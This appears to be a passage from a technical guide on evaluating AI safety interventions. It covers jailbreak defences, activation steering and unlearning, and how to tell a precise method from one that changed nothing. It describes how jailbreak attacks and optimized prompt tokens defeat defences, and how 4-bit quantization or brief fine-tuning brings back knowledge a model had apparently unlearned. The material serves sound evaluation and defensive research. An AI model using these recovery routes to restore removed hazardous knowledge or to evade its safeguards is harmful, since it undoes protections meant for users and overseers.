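# How to tell a precise AI safety intervention from one that changed nothing

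## Why a safety method without side effects may have done nothing

A safety intervention is a change that a developer makes to a language model, or to the software around it, to reduce harmful behaviour. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang et al., 2026) sorts defences against jailbreaks (prompts that try to get past a model's refusals) by where the defence acts. Some, such as safety instructions and filters, work at the model's interface. Others use further training to change the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. A third group leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes while the model is writing. Activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations, works this way. Unlearning is further training meant to remove the model's knowledge of a chosen forget set, such as a collection of private documents, while preserving its knowledge of the retain set.

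Evaluators run the same tests before and after the intervention, and most papers report three measures. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the model carries out, also called the attack success rate when the requests are jailbreaks or other attacks. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, and evaluators test for it with harmless requests that look harmful at a glance. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026), for example, includes a request about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Utility is performance on ordinary tasks, usually measured as accuracy on benchmarks such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

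An intervention's target effect is the change in harmful compliance, and its side effects are any increase in over-refusal or loss of utility. The intervention is precise if its target effect is substantial and its side effects are negligible, and inert if its target effect is zero or too small to matter. Both precise and inert methods can leave over-refusal and utility nearly unchanged, so you can't distinguish them by those scores alone.

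### Efficacy and specificity

Goyal and Daumé name the two things that an evaluation has to establish. Efficacy is whether the intervention changes the property it aims at, and specificity is whether it changes only that property. For specificity they take each score m and compute

Δ = m(M′) − m(M),

where M is the original model and M′ the modified one. If the intervention does nothing, M′ and M are the same model, and Δ is zero for any m, give or take some sampling noise. More benchmarks do not help, because the inert method gets zero on those as well.

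More sensitive measures of side effects don't rule out an ineffective method either. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) study model editing, which rewrites single facts inside a model. They argue that the usual specificity scores are not sensitive enough and can make a method appear to gain a lot with negligible side effects. They propose measuring how far the edited model's output has drifted from the original's, most simply with KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another). This can catch damage that the older scores miss. But an edit that changed nothing has a KL divergence of exactly zero, the best possible value.

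Some researchers in model editing guard against this. *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that locality, the field's other word for specificity, is "inherently 100% when no edit is effectively applied". On the model LLaMA-3, an older method called KN scored 82.6 and 87.6 on the paper's two locality tests, against 41.9 and 31.5 for the popular method ROME. But ROME's edits succeeded 99.4% of the time, and KN's only 17.1%, below the unedited model's 23.1% on the same questions. The paper prints KN's locality scores in grey to mark them as invalid.

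Goyal and Daumé's own results contain a milder case. Their steering methods were meant to reduce over-refusal without weakening refusal of harmful requests. They tested specificity by checking whether the models kept their general abilities, still refused plainly harmful requests, and still refused them under jailbreak attack. All five methods made the models easier to jailbreak. On Llama-8B and Qwen-7B, a method called SSV reduced jailbreak robustness the least, so anyone choosing by that measure alone would have picked it. But SSV also did the least to reduce over-refusal. It raised compliance with harmless requests by 4 percentage points on one benchmark and lowered it on the other, by 21 points on Llama and 2 on Qwen.

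### Three methods on one model

In a hypothetical example, a team tests one model on 500 harmful prompts, 500 harmless prompts that look harmful, and 2,000 utility questions. It then tries three interventions.

| | Harmful prompts carried out | Harmless prompts refused | Utility questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 100 (20.0%) | 40 (8.0%) | 1,240 (62.0%) |
| Method A | 30 (6.0%) | 45 (9.0%) | 1,230 (61.5%) |
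| Method B | 92 (18.4%) | 41 (8.2%) | 1,240 (62.0%) |
| Method C | 10 (2.0%) | 150 (30.0%) | 1,160 (58.0%) |

Method B adds one refusal and loses no utility questions. Method A adds five refusals and loses ten questions, and method C adds 110 and loses 80. A paper that ranks methods by side effects puts B first and can truthfully say that it has almost none. The same ranking would put the unmodified model above B. Ranking by harmful compliance alone is also a mistake, because it puts C first even though C refuses nearly a third of the harmless prompts.

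Method A looks like the precise one, but its row leaves questions open. A confidence interval is needed to judge whether B's eight fewer compliances are more than luck, and an equivalence test is needed to judge whether A's five extra refusals are few enough to ignore.

Combining the columns helps only if the formula gives a bad score to an intervention that lacks the target effect. Suppose the team averages the harmful compliance rate and the over-refusal rate, with lower being better. A scores 7.5, B 13.3, the unmodified model 14.0 and C 16.0. A has the best score, but the unmodified model still scores better than C, which stopped 90 of the 100 harmful answers. The ratio of harmful answers prevented to extra refusals has a similar weakness. B prevents eight harmful answers for each extra refusal and C fewer than one, so B looks efficient, and its ratio would be infinite if it caused no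 extra refusals.

Model editing has a stricter convention. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) calculates its overall score as the harmonic mean of efficacy, specificity and generalization (whether the edit also holds when the question is reworded). A harmonic mean is zero if any of its parts is zero, so an edit with zero efficacy scores zero overall, even if its specificity is perfect. A pair of thresholds also works. For unlearning hazardous knowledge, *CALIBURN* (2026) requires over 80% of the effect of RMU, an established unlearning method, and a utility drop of no more than 15%. In the invented example, a rule requiring at least half of the harmful compliance to be removed and at most ten extra refusals would pass A and fail B and C.

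### Five explanations for a clean result

When a paper reports negligible side effects, any of five things may have happened, and the side-effect columns in its results table look much the same in each case.

The method may never have run. An evaluation script can load the original weights by mistake, or a steering vector can fail to attach to its layer while the program runs without an error. Figures like B's can still appear, because a model that samples its words at random will answer a few prompts differently on every run.

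A method may also have no side effects because it was applied too weakly. Its strength depends on settings such as the size of a steering vector, the learning rate, or the threshold of a filter. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) fine-tuned small models on a set of documents and then tried to make them unlearn some of those documents. For comparison, they repeated the fine-tuning without the documents to be unlearned. They expressed each method's effect as a fraction of the change that this retraining produced in the model's loss, its average error in predicting the deleted text. Zero means no change, and one means the method matched retraining. To pass, a method had to reach 0.5 on the forget set and stay within 0.2 on the retain set, among other conditions. One common method had too little effect at its weaker settings and damaged utility at its stronger ones, and none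 of the configurations they tried passed every condition.

Weak methods can score very well on utility. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) reports a comparison in which a method called O³ has the highest utility but fails to forget. The likely reason is that O³ uses a detector to adjust the strength of unlearning according to how closely each query resembles the forget set. On a different benchmark, O³ did forget but lost most of its utility, so a method that is inert in one setting can be destructive in another. Sometimes it is unclear from the scores whether a method had a weak effect or none. In *Nullify* (2026), a baseline called LUNAR scores −99.8 on a privacy measure, where the original model scores −98.7 and a properly retrained one would score near zero.

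A third possibility is that the method changed the model's outputs a good deal without reducing the harmful behaviour. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) tested eleven defences on six models. One defence, Self-Paraphrase, rewords a request before the model answers it. It rarely led to refusals of harmless prompts, but five of the six models accepted more unsafe requests with it than with no defence. On Llama, the rate rose from 7.5% to 31.5%. A perplexity filter, which blocks text that looks statistically odd, was among the best defences at preserving task performance, but it lowered acceptance of unsafe requests by one percentage point or less on five of the six models. It also refused many harmless requests. The test of the filter was not quite fair, because the unsafe requests were in ordinary English and such filters are designed to catch strings of gibberish.

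More refusals don't prove a target effect either. When *REINS* (2026) tested only the refusal-raising half of its steering method, explicit refusals increased but many harmful continuations remained.

Harmful behaviour may also have fallen for a reason other than the mechanism the method is supposed to use. Gulati and Wunder gave their fine-tuned models a routine update on 200 new documents, without deleting anything. This moved the models by 0.13 on their forgetting scale for one dataset and 0.06 for the other, whereas repeating the original training with a different random seed moved them by almost nothing. An unlearning method that scored 0.13 would therefore have shown no more effect than a routine update can produce. Damage to a model can also look like successful forgetting. At four of seven strengths, one method's average on a standard test of whether a model remembers its training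 documents suggested success, but the model's perplexity on the documents it was supposed to keep had risen at least twelvefold. A utility test detects this damage, but it would not detect that a forgetting score came from a routine update.

The remaining explanation is that the method is precise. A precise method reduces harmful compliance by an amount that matters, does so through its active ingredient, and has small side effects. Over-refusal and utility scores measure only the side effects.

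### A "utility preserved" claim in a real table

*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, a different group despite the surnames) compares seven existing defences with its own training method. Its trade-off score is the plain average of attack success and over-refusal, so lower is better. Some of the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct are shown below in per cent, with the last column averaging the six benchmarks that the paper lists separately.

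| | Attack success | Over-refusal | Trade-off score | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 46.1 | 13.5 | 29.8 | 66.0 |
| WHP | 47.7 | 13.6 | 30.7 | 64.1 |
| NPO | 5.3 | 68.3 | 36.8 | 65.2 |
| RB | 4.0 | 81.1 | 42.5 | 66.4 |
| The team's own method | 12.2 | 21.0 | 16.6 | 65.2 |

WHP, an unlearning method, slightly increases attack success. Yet both WHP and the unmodified model get better trade-off scores than NPO, RB and two other defences, all of which cut attack success to below 17%.

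As is common, the team compares benchmark scores with the original model's to show that utility fell only slightly. It reports that the decline "does not exceed 1.5%" and takes this as a sign that general capabilities are intact. That limit holds for the average, which fell by 0.8 points on Mistral, but not for HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, which fell by 2.4. The utility tables cover Mistral and Llama but not Qwen, the third model in the study.

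Even a utility column with no losses would have settled little, because utility benchmarks consist mostly of questions that no model would refuse. RB's average utility score is slightly above the unmodified model's, yet RB refuses four out of five of the harmless prompts in the over-refusal tests.

The first column supports the team's method on Mistral, where attack success falls from 46.1% to 12.2% while over-refusal rises by 7.5 points. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method again has the best trade-off score, 15.9 against 16.6 for the unmodified model, but attack success falls only from 18.1% to 17.1%, about as much as with method B in the invented example. Four other defences reduce attack success on Qwen to between 6% and 11%, but their over-refusal is above 50%, and all four score worse than the unmodified model.

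## Checking that the weights changed

A one-point fall in attack success, like the one on Qwen, could come from a weak method, chance, or an evaluation script that loaded the original model. Comparing the two models' weights takes minutes and can rule out the loading mistake before anyone runs a benchmark.

The comparison is meant for interventions that change weights. System prompts, filters and activation steering don't change them, so any difference between the two sets of weights means that the before and after scores come from different models.

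### File hashes and adapters

A hash is a short string computed from the contents of a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files almost never do. If the original and modified weight files have the same hash, the intervention changed nothing in them. The hash should be computed from the file that the evaluation script loads, because that file may be an old copy instead of the trained one.

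Different file hashes don't prove that the weights changed, because saving the same weights in a different order or splitting them across more files also changes the hashes. Comparing each tensor (a named block of weights) separately avoids this problem. In *Lost in the bf16 Cast*, Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026) compared tensors this way to test whether a published export program could have produced four released models. When they ran the program, its output matched all four releases byte for byte in every tensor.

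Many teams leave the original weights as they are and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) on top. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, write the output of a layer with an adapter as

h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx,

where x is the layer's input, W₀ its original weight matrix, and A and B the two thin matrices that make up the adapter. The rank r is their narrow dimension, and α is a scaling constant. With a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

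By convention, A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and a new adapter has no effect. The first weight update in training makes B nonzero. If B is still all zeros in the model under test, either the adapter never trained or the program created a fresh one instead of loading the saved one. The second can happen when the names in the adapter file don't match the names of the model's layers. The model then runs normally but gives the same answers as the original. The evaluation program can catch this by computing the size of (α/r)BA for every layer that should have an adapter. This check misses an adapter that is loaded but switched off, which only a comparison of outputs will reveal.

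Inspecting the running program is more reliable than reading its code. In *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, Singh (2026) audited 12 open codebases for fine-tuning robot-control models to find the precision at which each keeps the weights it trains. The default recipe for one model, SmolVLA, looked safe in the code, but at runtime 96.6 million of its 99.9 million trainable weights were in the low-precision format. The program had copied that setting from another component's configuration, and it accepted but ignored the user's option for higher precision.

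### Counting the weights that differ

The next check is the share of stored weights that differ between the two models. The test should be exact equality. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier work that counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by less than a fixed tolerance. Many models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format whose values lie closer together near zero, so a fixed tolerance is stricter for some weights than for others. With a tolerance of 0.00001, for instance, a weight near 0.0005 could move by two stored values and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues treat two bf16 values as equal if they differ by at most 0.1% of the larger one. Neighbouring bf16 values are always further apart than that, so this rule is equivalent to exact equality.

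Checking whether each tensor changed at all is too crude. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed a 30-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. A typical update changed about 0.6% of the bf16 weights, but these were so scattered that more than 94% of the tensors contained at least one changed weight.

The normal share of unchanged weights depends on the type of training. In the released models that Zhu and colleagues compared, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) left 0.6% to 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% unchanged. Finding 80% of the weights unchanged would therefore be a warning sign after supervised fine-tuning but normal after reinforcement learning.

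### Relative change by layer

The count ignores how far each weight moved. To measure that, compute for every layer

‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖,

where ΔW is the new weight matrix minus the old one, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If a share p of the weights moves by δ, and a typical weight has size s, the ratio is √p × δ/s. Suppose s is 0.02. Moving every weight by 0.0001 gives a ratio of 0.005, and so does moving one weight in a hundred by 0.001. It is therefore worth reporting the count and the ratio together.

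A single ratio for the whole model can hide a mistake. When a method trains only a few layers and freezes the rest, the ratio should be exactly zero in the frozen layers and above zero in the trained ones. If the ratio is zero in a layer that should have trained, the optimizer (the part of the training program that updates the weights) may never have received that layer's weights, or its updates may have been too small to store.

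### How rounding erases small updates

A bf16 number has 7 bits for its fraction, which allows 128 values between one power of two and the next. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, give the gap between neighbouring values near a weight w as

u(w) = 2^(⌊log₂|w|⌋ − 7).

For w = 0.02, the gap between adjacent stored values is 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012. Each new value is rounded to the nearest stored one, so an update has to exceed half the gap, about 0.00006, to have any effect. A step of 0.00001 rounds back to the starting value, so even a thousand such steps leave the weight unchanged if each is rounded before the next.

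The usual remedy is to keep a second copy of the weights in fp32, a 32-bit format with far finer spacing, where small steps can add up. After seven steps in the same direction, a weight in this copy has moved by 0.00007, and its bf16 version changes to the next value. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) calls an update absorbed if the bf16 value is the same before and after it. Absorbed updates are lost permanently unless an fp32 copy stores them until they add up to a change in the bf16 value.

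In October 2026, Singh measured how many updates were lost. Every hundred steps, a probe compared the weights before and after one optimizer step and counted the values that had not changed. When SmolVLA trained entirely in bf16, between 79% and 99% of updates were lost at a learning rate of 0.0001, and between 96% and 99.95% at 0.00001. With an fp32 copy of the weights, at most 0.2% of weights stayed unchanged in a step. The expected minimum at the higher rate had been only 12%, calculated from the sizes of the model's weights and assuming updates as large as the learning rate. The measured share was much higher because most updates are far smaller than that.

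The problem was hard to detect from the training loss. Singh fine-tuned a larger robot model, π0.5, at a tenth of its default learning rate. The final loss was 0.25 without the fp32 copy and 0.19 with it, but the robot completed only 5.1% of its tasks without the copy, compared with 80.9% with it. At the default rate, the success rates were much closer, at 89.0% without the copy and 97.7% with it.

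Low learning rates are common in safety work because they protect utility, but rounding makes their effect smaller than the rate suggests. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, found that without an fp32 copy of the weights, the share of the intended improvement that survives rounding grows roughly in proportion to the learning rate. Over the range where this holds, cutting the rate tenfold reduces both the intended improvement per step and the share that survives by a factor of ten, so the expected improvement per step falls about a hundredfold.

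An fp32 copy does not solve the problem if people use a bf16 version of the model. In one of the reinforcement learning runs that Hu and colleagues measured, each update changed 99.46% of the fp32 weights but only 0.61% of their bf16 counterparts. Gao and Gao found that the bf16 model lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the fp32 weights. In one experiment, a single training step raised the fp32 model's accuracy on 64 logic puzzles from 17% to 84%, while the bf16 model was still at 19% after three steps. But a saved fp32 model sometimes scored 12 to 50 points below the bf16 model exported from it.

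Export can also undo training that had worked. Sahai and colleagues studied ternary models, in which most weights are stored as −1, 0 or +1 with a shared scale. Fine-tuning adjusts a high-precision version of each weight, and the stored code changes only when that version crosses a threshold. The export programs first round the high-precision weights to bf16, which can move a weight that has barely crossed the threshold back over it. After they fine-tuned Falcon-E-1B on school mathematics at a very low learning rate, this rounding reverted 96.3% of the newly added nonzero codes. The share of answers that were both correct and in the trained format fell from 58.8% to 0.8%. When any correct final number counted, accuracy fell only to 47.1%, so the model had lost much of the format but kept some of its mathematical ability. At the developer's documented learning rate, which is 160 times higher,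 rounding reverted 0.6% of the additions and made no detectable difference to accuracy. A check that the weights changed should therefore use the exported file, at the precision users will run.

### How 4-bit storage can undo unlearning

Quantization stores weights at lower precision to save memory. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so rounding is far coarser than in bf16. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that quantizing a model can bring back knowledge it had apparently forgotten. Newer methods address the problem, but most of the later work builds on this result.

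Zhang and colleagues noted that three popular unlearning benchmarks used peak learning rates between 0.00000001 and 0.00001, while Llama-3-8B's developers trained it at 0.0003. Unlearning methods also often include a term that keeps the model's behaviour on the retain set steady. Zhang and colleagues hypothesized that these two precautions leave the weights so close to the original that 4-bit rounding maps both models to nearly the same values. Since quantizing the original model preserves most of its knowledge, quantizing the unlearned model would then restore the forgotten knowledge.

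They tested this with six methods, which combine two algorithms with three ways of running each. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the text of the forget set less likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats that text as examples of bad answers. They ran each algorithm alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, and with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. The forget sets were BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. They measured whether the model could continue the forgotten text word for word, whether it could answer questions about that text, whether it showed signs of having been trained on it, and how well it answered questions about the retain set. Then they rounded the weights to 8 bits and to 4 bits and repeated the measurements.

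Models unlearned using methods with a retain-set term kept, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. GPTQ and AWQ, two more careful 4-bit techniques, gave about the same results as simple rounding to 4 bits. Gradient ascent alone showed no recovery, but only because it had destroyed the model, whose utility score was zero before and after quantization.

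The news results for gradient ascent with the prediction penalty show the pattern:

| | Word-for-word memory, full precision | Word-for-word memory, 4-bit | Utility, full precision | Utility, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 34.2 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| After unlearning | 14.1 | 33.8 | 23.1 | 45.8 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 18.5 | 55.0 | 46.5 |

At 4 bits, the unlearned model scores almost the same as the original on both measures. Its utility nearly doubles because quantization removed the damage along with the forgetting. Anyone who compared only the utility of the two 4-bit models would find a loss of 2.4 points and might call the method precise. Quantization did not raise the memory score of the retrained model, which serves as a control because it had never seen the articles.

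The reported size of this effect depends on the baseline. For the news articles, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a rise from 13% to 54%. Those percentages match the average word-for-word score of the four methods with a retain-set term, divided by the full-precision original's 58.4. Dividing the same quantized scores by the 4-bit original's 34.2 gives 92%. The 4-bit original is the better baseline because it is the model users would have had without unlearning.

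### Why so few weights change level

Zhang and colleagues give the gap between quantization levels as

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1),

where N is the number of bits and max|w| is the largest weight in a block that shares one scale. If the largest weight is 0.2, the 4-bit gap is 0.2/8 = 0.025. Suppose that unlearning moves every weight in the block by 0.0001. A weight changes level only if it started within 0.0001 of the point where rounding switches from one level to the next. If the weights lie evenly between those points, that is true of 0.0001/0.025, or 0.4% of them. The other 99.6% end up at the same value as in the quantized original. At 8 bits the gap is about 0.0016, and 6.4% of the weights change level.

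However, identical weights may not fully explain the failure. The 0.4% of weights that do change level move by 0.025, 250 times as far as the method intended, so the average movement is preserved but concentrated in those few weights. Rounding also shifts all the other weights away from the values that unlearning had settled on. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to sharpness, meaning that the forgetting holds only within a narrow region around the trained weights, so small disturbances undo it. Their plots of the loss around one unlearned news model fit this account, though a plot along two random directions covers very little of a space with billions of dimensions. Both explanations could be true, since a method that makes small updates has little margin against either kind of error.

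Quantization also doesn't reverse unlearning in every case, so each model needs its own test. Abitante and colleagues ran the same six methods on Llama-2-7B and got different results with full fine-tuning. In the 2024 experiment, 4-bit quantization had raised word-for-word memory of the Harry Potter novels from 12.4 to 70.9 after unlearning with NPO and the prediction penalty. In Abitante's experiment, it lowered that score from 51.4 to 38.7, and utility fell from 60.3 to 48.5. Their model had forgotten much less before quantization, but that can't be the only reason for the difference, because gradient ascent with the same penalty had reduced word-for-word memory of the novels to zero, and it stayed at zero at 4 bits.

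### Quantization-robust methods

Larger updates can help forgetting survive 4-bit quantization. Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2024 with SURE, which uses a high learning rate but updates only the parts of the model most involved in the knowledge to be forgotten. On the novels, combining SURE with gradient ascent and the prediction penalty reduced 4-bit word-for-word memory from 75.6 to 16.4. The larger updates also had larger side effects. In the version with ordinary retain-set training, the score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

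Abitante and colleagues instead train an adapter, at learning rates of 0.0001 and above, and merge it into the weights before quantizing, so its changes are rounded along with the rest of the weights. With NPO and retain-set training on the novels, the memory score was 22.7 at full precision and 20.3 at 4 bits, while utility fell only slightly, from 59.7 to 58.1. The method worked less well on the news articles, where the adapter version forgot less than ordinary fine-tuning even before quantization, with a memory score of 46.4 against 26.9.

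*QUAIL* (2026) adds a penalty when the unlearned model's raw output scores are too close to the original's, which pushes the weights further across the rounding boundaries. It reports substantially less recovery of the unlearned knowledge at 4 bits, with competitive utility.

Wang and colleagues simulate rounding errors during training so that the model settles in a flatter region. They also update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. For the method in the table above, this lowered 4-bit word-for-word memory from 33.8 to 22.2, and the score on questions about the articles from 50.9 to 33.0. The full-precision scores without their technique were 14.1 and 27.1, so some recovery remained. But the retrained model, which never saw the articles, is a fairer target than zero, and it scored 18.5 and 36.0 at 4 bits.

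Other developers now test whether unlearning survives quantization. *KUDA* (2026), whose method unlearns by changing the model's internal representations, found no consistent recovery of the unlearned knowledge at 4 or 8 bits, although 4-bit rounding reduced utility somewhat. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its method, MASC, keeps the model's memory of both the news articles and the novels low at 4 bits.

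### Small changes that matter and large ones that don't

A method can work even if it changes the weights very little. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, reinforcement learning, a standard way to improve a model's reasoning, left up to 92% of weights unchanged. Gao and Gao used a learning rate of one millionth in the training step that took their fp32 model from 17% to 84%.

A count can also miss the part of the model that changed. Sahai and colleagues trained a ternary model, BitNet 2B-4T, without an fp32 copy, and none of its codes changed, yet its accuracy under the strict format rule rose by 55.9 points. A ternary model also has scales and some layers in ordinary precision, so the change must have been in those. Most of the gain seems to have been in formatting. When any correct final number counted, accuracy rose by 4.9 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

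Large differences in weights can be just as misleading, because the hidden units of a network have no natural order. If you swap two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, many weights change but the network computes the same function. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) cite this symmetry in *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* as a reason to judge unlearning by outputs instead of by distance in weights. Fine-tuning is unlikely to swap many units, so the problem is most serious when comparing an unlearned model with one trained separately.

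Some of the change that unlearning causes may also be unnecessary. In *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) took models that had already forgotten the target material and trained them to behave more like the original model on other topics. This generally brought their internal activations closer to the original's and left the forgetting largely intact. They measured activations and outputs, not weights, but the result is a reason not to judge the intended effect by the size of the change.

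### When a recovery test teaches the answers

Researchers also test unlearning by trying to bring the knowledge back with a little fine-tuning. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) classify the results by whether the forgetting is reversible and whether it is catastrophic, meaning that unlearning also damaged knowledge the model was supposed to keep. The ideal is irreversible forgetting without that damage, and they found only one case that seemed to qualify. Repeated deletion requests could ruin a model, sometimes beyond repair. After a single request, most of the forgetting was reversible and the damage was modest. For example, with gradient ascent and a prediction penalty, Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 71.0% at the lowest learning rate, and one round of fine-tuning brought it back to about 77%.

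A method that does nothing would also count as reversible under this scheme. At the same learning rate, training on random labels lowered forget-set accuracy by only 1.2 points, so there was hardly anything to recover. Evaluations have to report the original drop alongside the recovery.

A more serious objection is that the model may have been learning the material again, since the recovery data in the single-request experiments was the forget set itself. Xu and colleagues also tried retained and unrelated data in other experiments, and recovery was slower. But even data that leaves out the forgotten facts can teach a model to answer questions about them. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on multiple-choice questions about invented authors. Phi-1.5 predates the benchmark, so it had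 no knowledge of these authors to recover. Its accuracy still rose significantly on held-out questions about other invented authors, evidently because the questions contained patterns that helped it guess.

Prompts can carry information too. Feng and colleagues examined an attack that places 100 optimized tokens before each question. It had reached nearly 55% accuracy on a biology test of about 1,300 four-option questions. Storing that many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits, and 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500. This shows only that the answers could fit in the prompt, so they also tested whether a prompt could carry them. They trained a copy of a small model on the test questions until it had memorized them, then optimized a prompt on that copy. With this prompt, the original model, which had not been trained on the test questions, improved from 39.9% to 53.8%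 accuracy.

The objection doesn't invalidate every recovery result. Feng and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on just five examples from outside the forget set raised an unlearned model's accuracy from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it had before unlearning. Five examples are unlikely to contain enough biology to explain that gain. An evaluator can check this by running the same recovery procedure on a model that never learned the forget set, either one retrained without it or one released before the data existed. Only a larger gain in the unlearned model is evidence that it still had the knowledge.

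Simple rounding to 4 bits is less open to this objection because it uses no text. If an unlearned model starts reciting news articles after rounding and the retrained model does not, the unlearned model's weights must still have contained the articles.

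## Checking that the outputs changed, and what changed them

Comparing outputs works for every kind of intervention, including those that leave the weights unchanged. But outputs also vary for reasons unrelated to the intervention, so an evaluator first needs to know how much the unmodified model's answers vary between runs.

### The noise floor

The noise floor is the share of verdicts that switch between refusal and compliance when the unmodified model runs twice on the same prompts. If an intervention changes no more verdicts than a rerun does, there is no evidence yet that it did anything.

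A model's outputs can vary between runs even with random sampling turned off. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token (a word or part of a word), and at temperature zero the model always picks the most likely one. But servers process requests in batches of varying size, which can change how the arithmetic rounds, and a tiny difference is enough to change the pick when two tokens are almost equally likely. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found exact ties for the highest score at 0.15% to 6.21% of positions, because the models computed their token scores in bf16, a low-precision number format.

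*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that refusal decisions flipped at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature 1, and that a single run misclassified 7.6% of prompts. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers ran one safety benchmark five times on the same models at temperature 0.7. The scores varied enough that a lucky run could change a researcher's conclusion. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Repeating a test moved the gap between the two refusal rates by 1 to 6 percentage points.

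Total scores hide much of this variation because changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a rerun of the unmodified model in the invented example changes 40 of the 500 verdicts on harmful prompts. If each change is equally likely to go either way, the number of harmful answers will typically rise or fall by about six, the square root of 40. Method B produced eight fewer harmful answers than the unmodified model, a difference not much larger than a rerun alone might produce.

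### Answer flips

An intervention can also alter a model and leave its overall score almost the same, because changes in individual answers can cancel out. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared quantized models with the originals on seven benchmarks. Accuracy differed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the multiple-choice figures by a further 20% to 40%.

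A damaged model can gain almost as many right answers as it loses, because models are usually less sure of their wrong answers and a small disturbance changes a larger share of them. With one 4-bit method, Llama2-70B changed 5.0% of its right answers on MMLU and 13.2% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a model that starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000 would change 30 right answers and about 53 wrong ones. If half of the 53 become correct, accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, although about 56 answers have switched between right and wrong. An unchanged utility score is therefore weak evidence that an intervention did not change ordinary behaviour.

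An evaluator can do the same count for safety tests, recording how many harmful prompts went from compliance to refusal and how many went the other way. With an inert method, both numbers should be close to those from a rerun of the unmodified model. An effective method should move many more prompts to refusal than to compliance. These paired counts also allow a narrower confidence interval than two separate percentages.

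### KL divergence between next-token predictions

Flips register only when an answer changes. KL divergence also registers smaller shifts in the probabilities behind the answer. Both models read the same text, and at each position the evaluator compares the probabilities they give to the next token:

KL = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log[pₜ(v) / qₜ(v)].

Here T is the number of positions, pₜ(v) is the original model's probability for token v at position t, and qₜ(v) is the modified model's. Neither model samples anything, so the result has little of the randomness that affects written answers. If a steering vector never attached to its layer, the divergence will be zero or very close to it, even if the two sets of written answers differ. A filter that blocks requests outside the model doesn't change the model's own predictions, so the evaluator should count blocked requests instead.

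Felicio compared KL with total variation and with the share of positions at which the most likely token changes. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities, averaged over positions. Suppose the original model gives "I" a probability of 0.90 and "Sure" 0.10, and the modified model gives them 0.80 and 0.20. Total variation is 0.10, KL is 0.037, and the most likely token is still "I". If the probabilities had instead gone from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.45 and 0.55, total variation would again be 0.10 and KL only 0.020, but the most likely token would have changed to "Sure".

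Across 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models, the share of changed tokens was close to total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. So an average total variation of 0.02 means about two tokens in a hundred changed. Felicio did not test fine-tuning and cautions that the relation needs to be checked for it.

A large KL divergence shows that the model changed, but not whether the change was good. On Gemma-3-4B, Felicio compared two methods of deleting weights at the same KL on school mathematics and with nearly the same share of changed tokens. One method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. KL is therefore more useful for matching a control to the real intervention than for judging either.

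### Harmful prompts, ordinary prompts and the first few tokens

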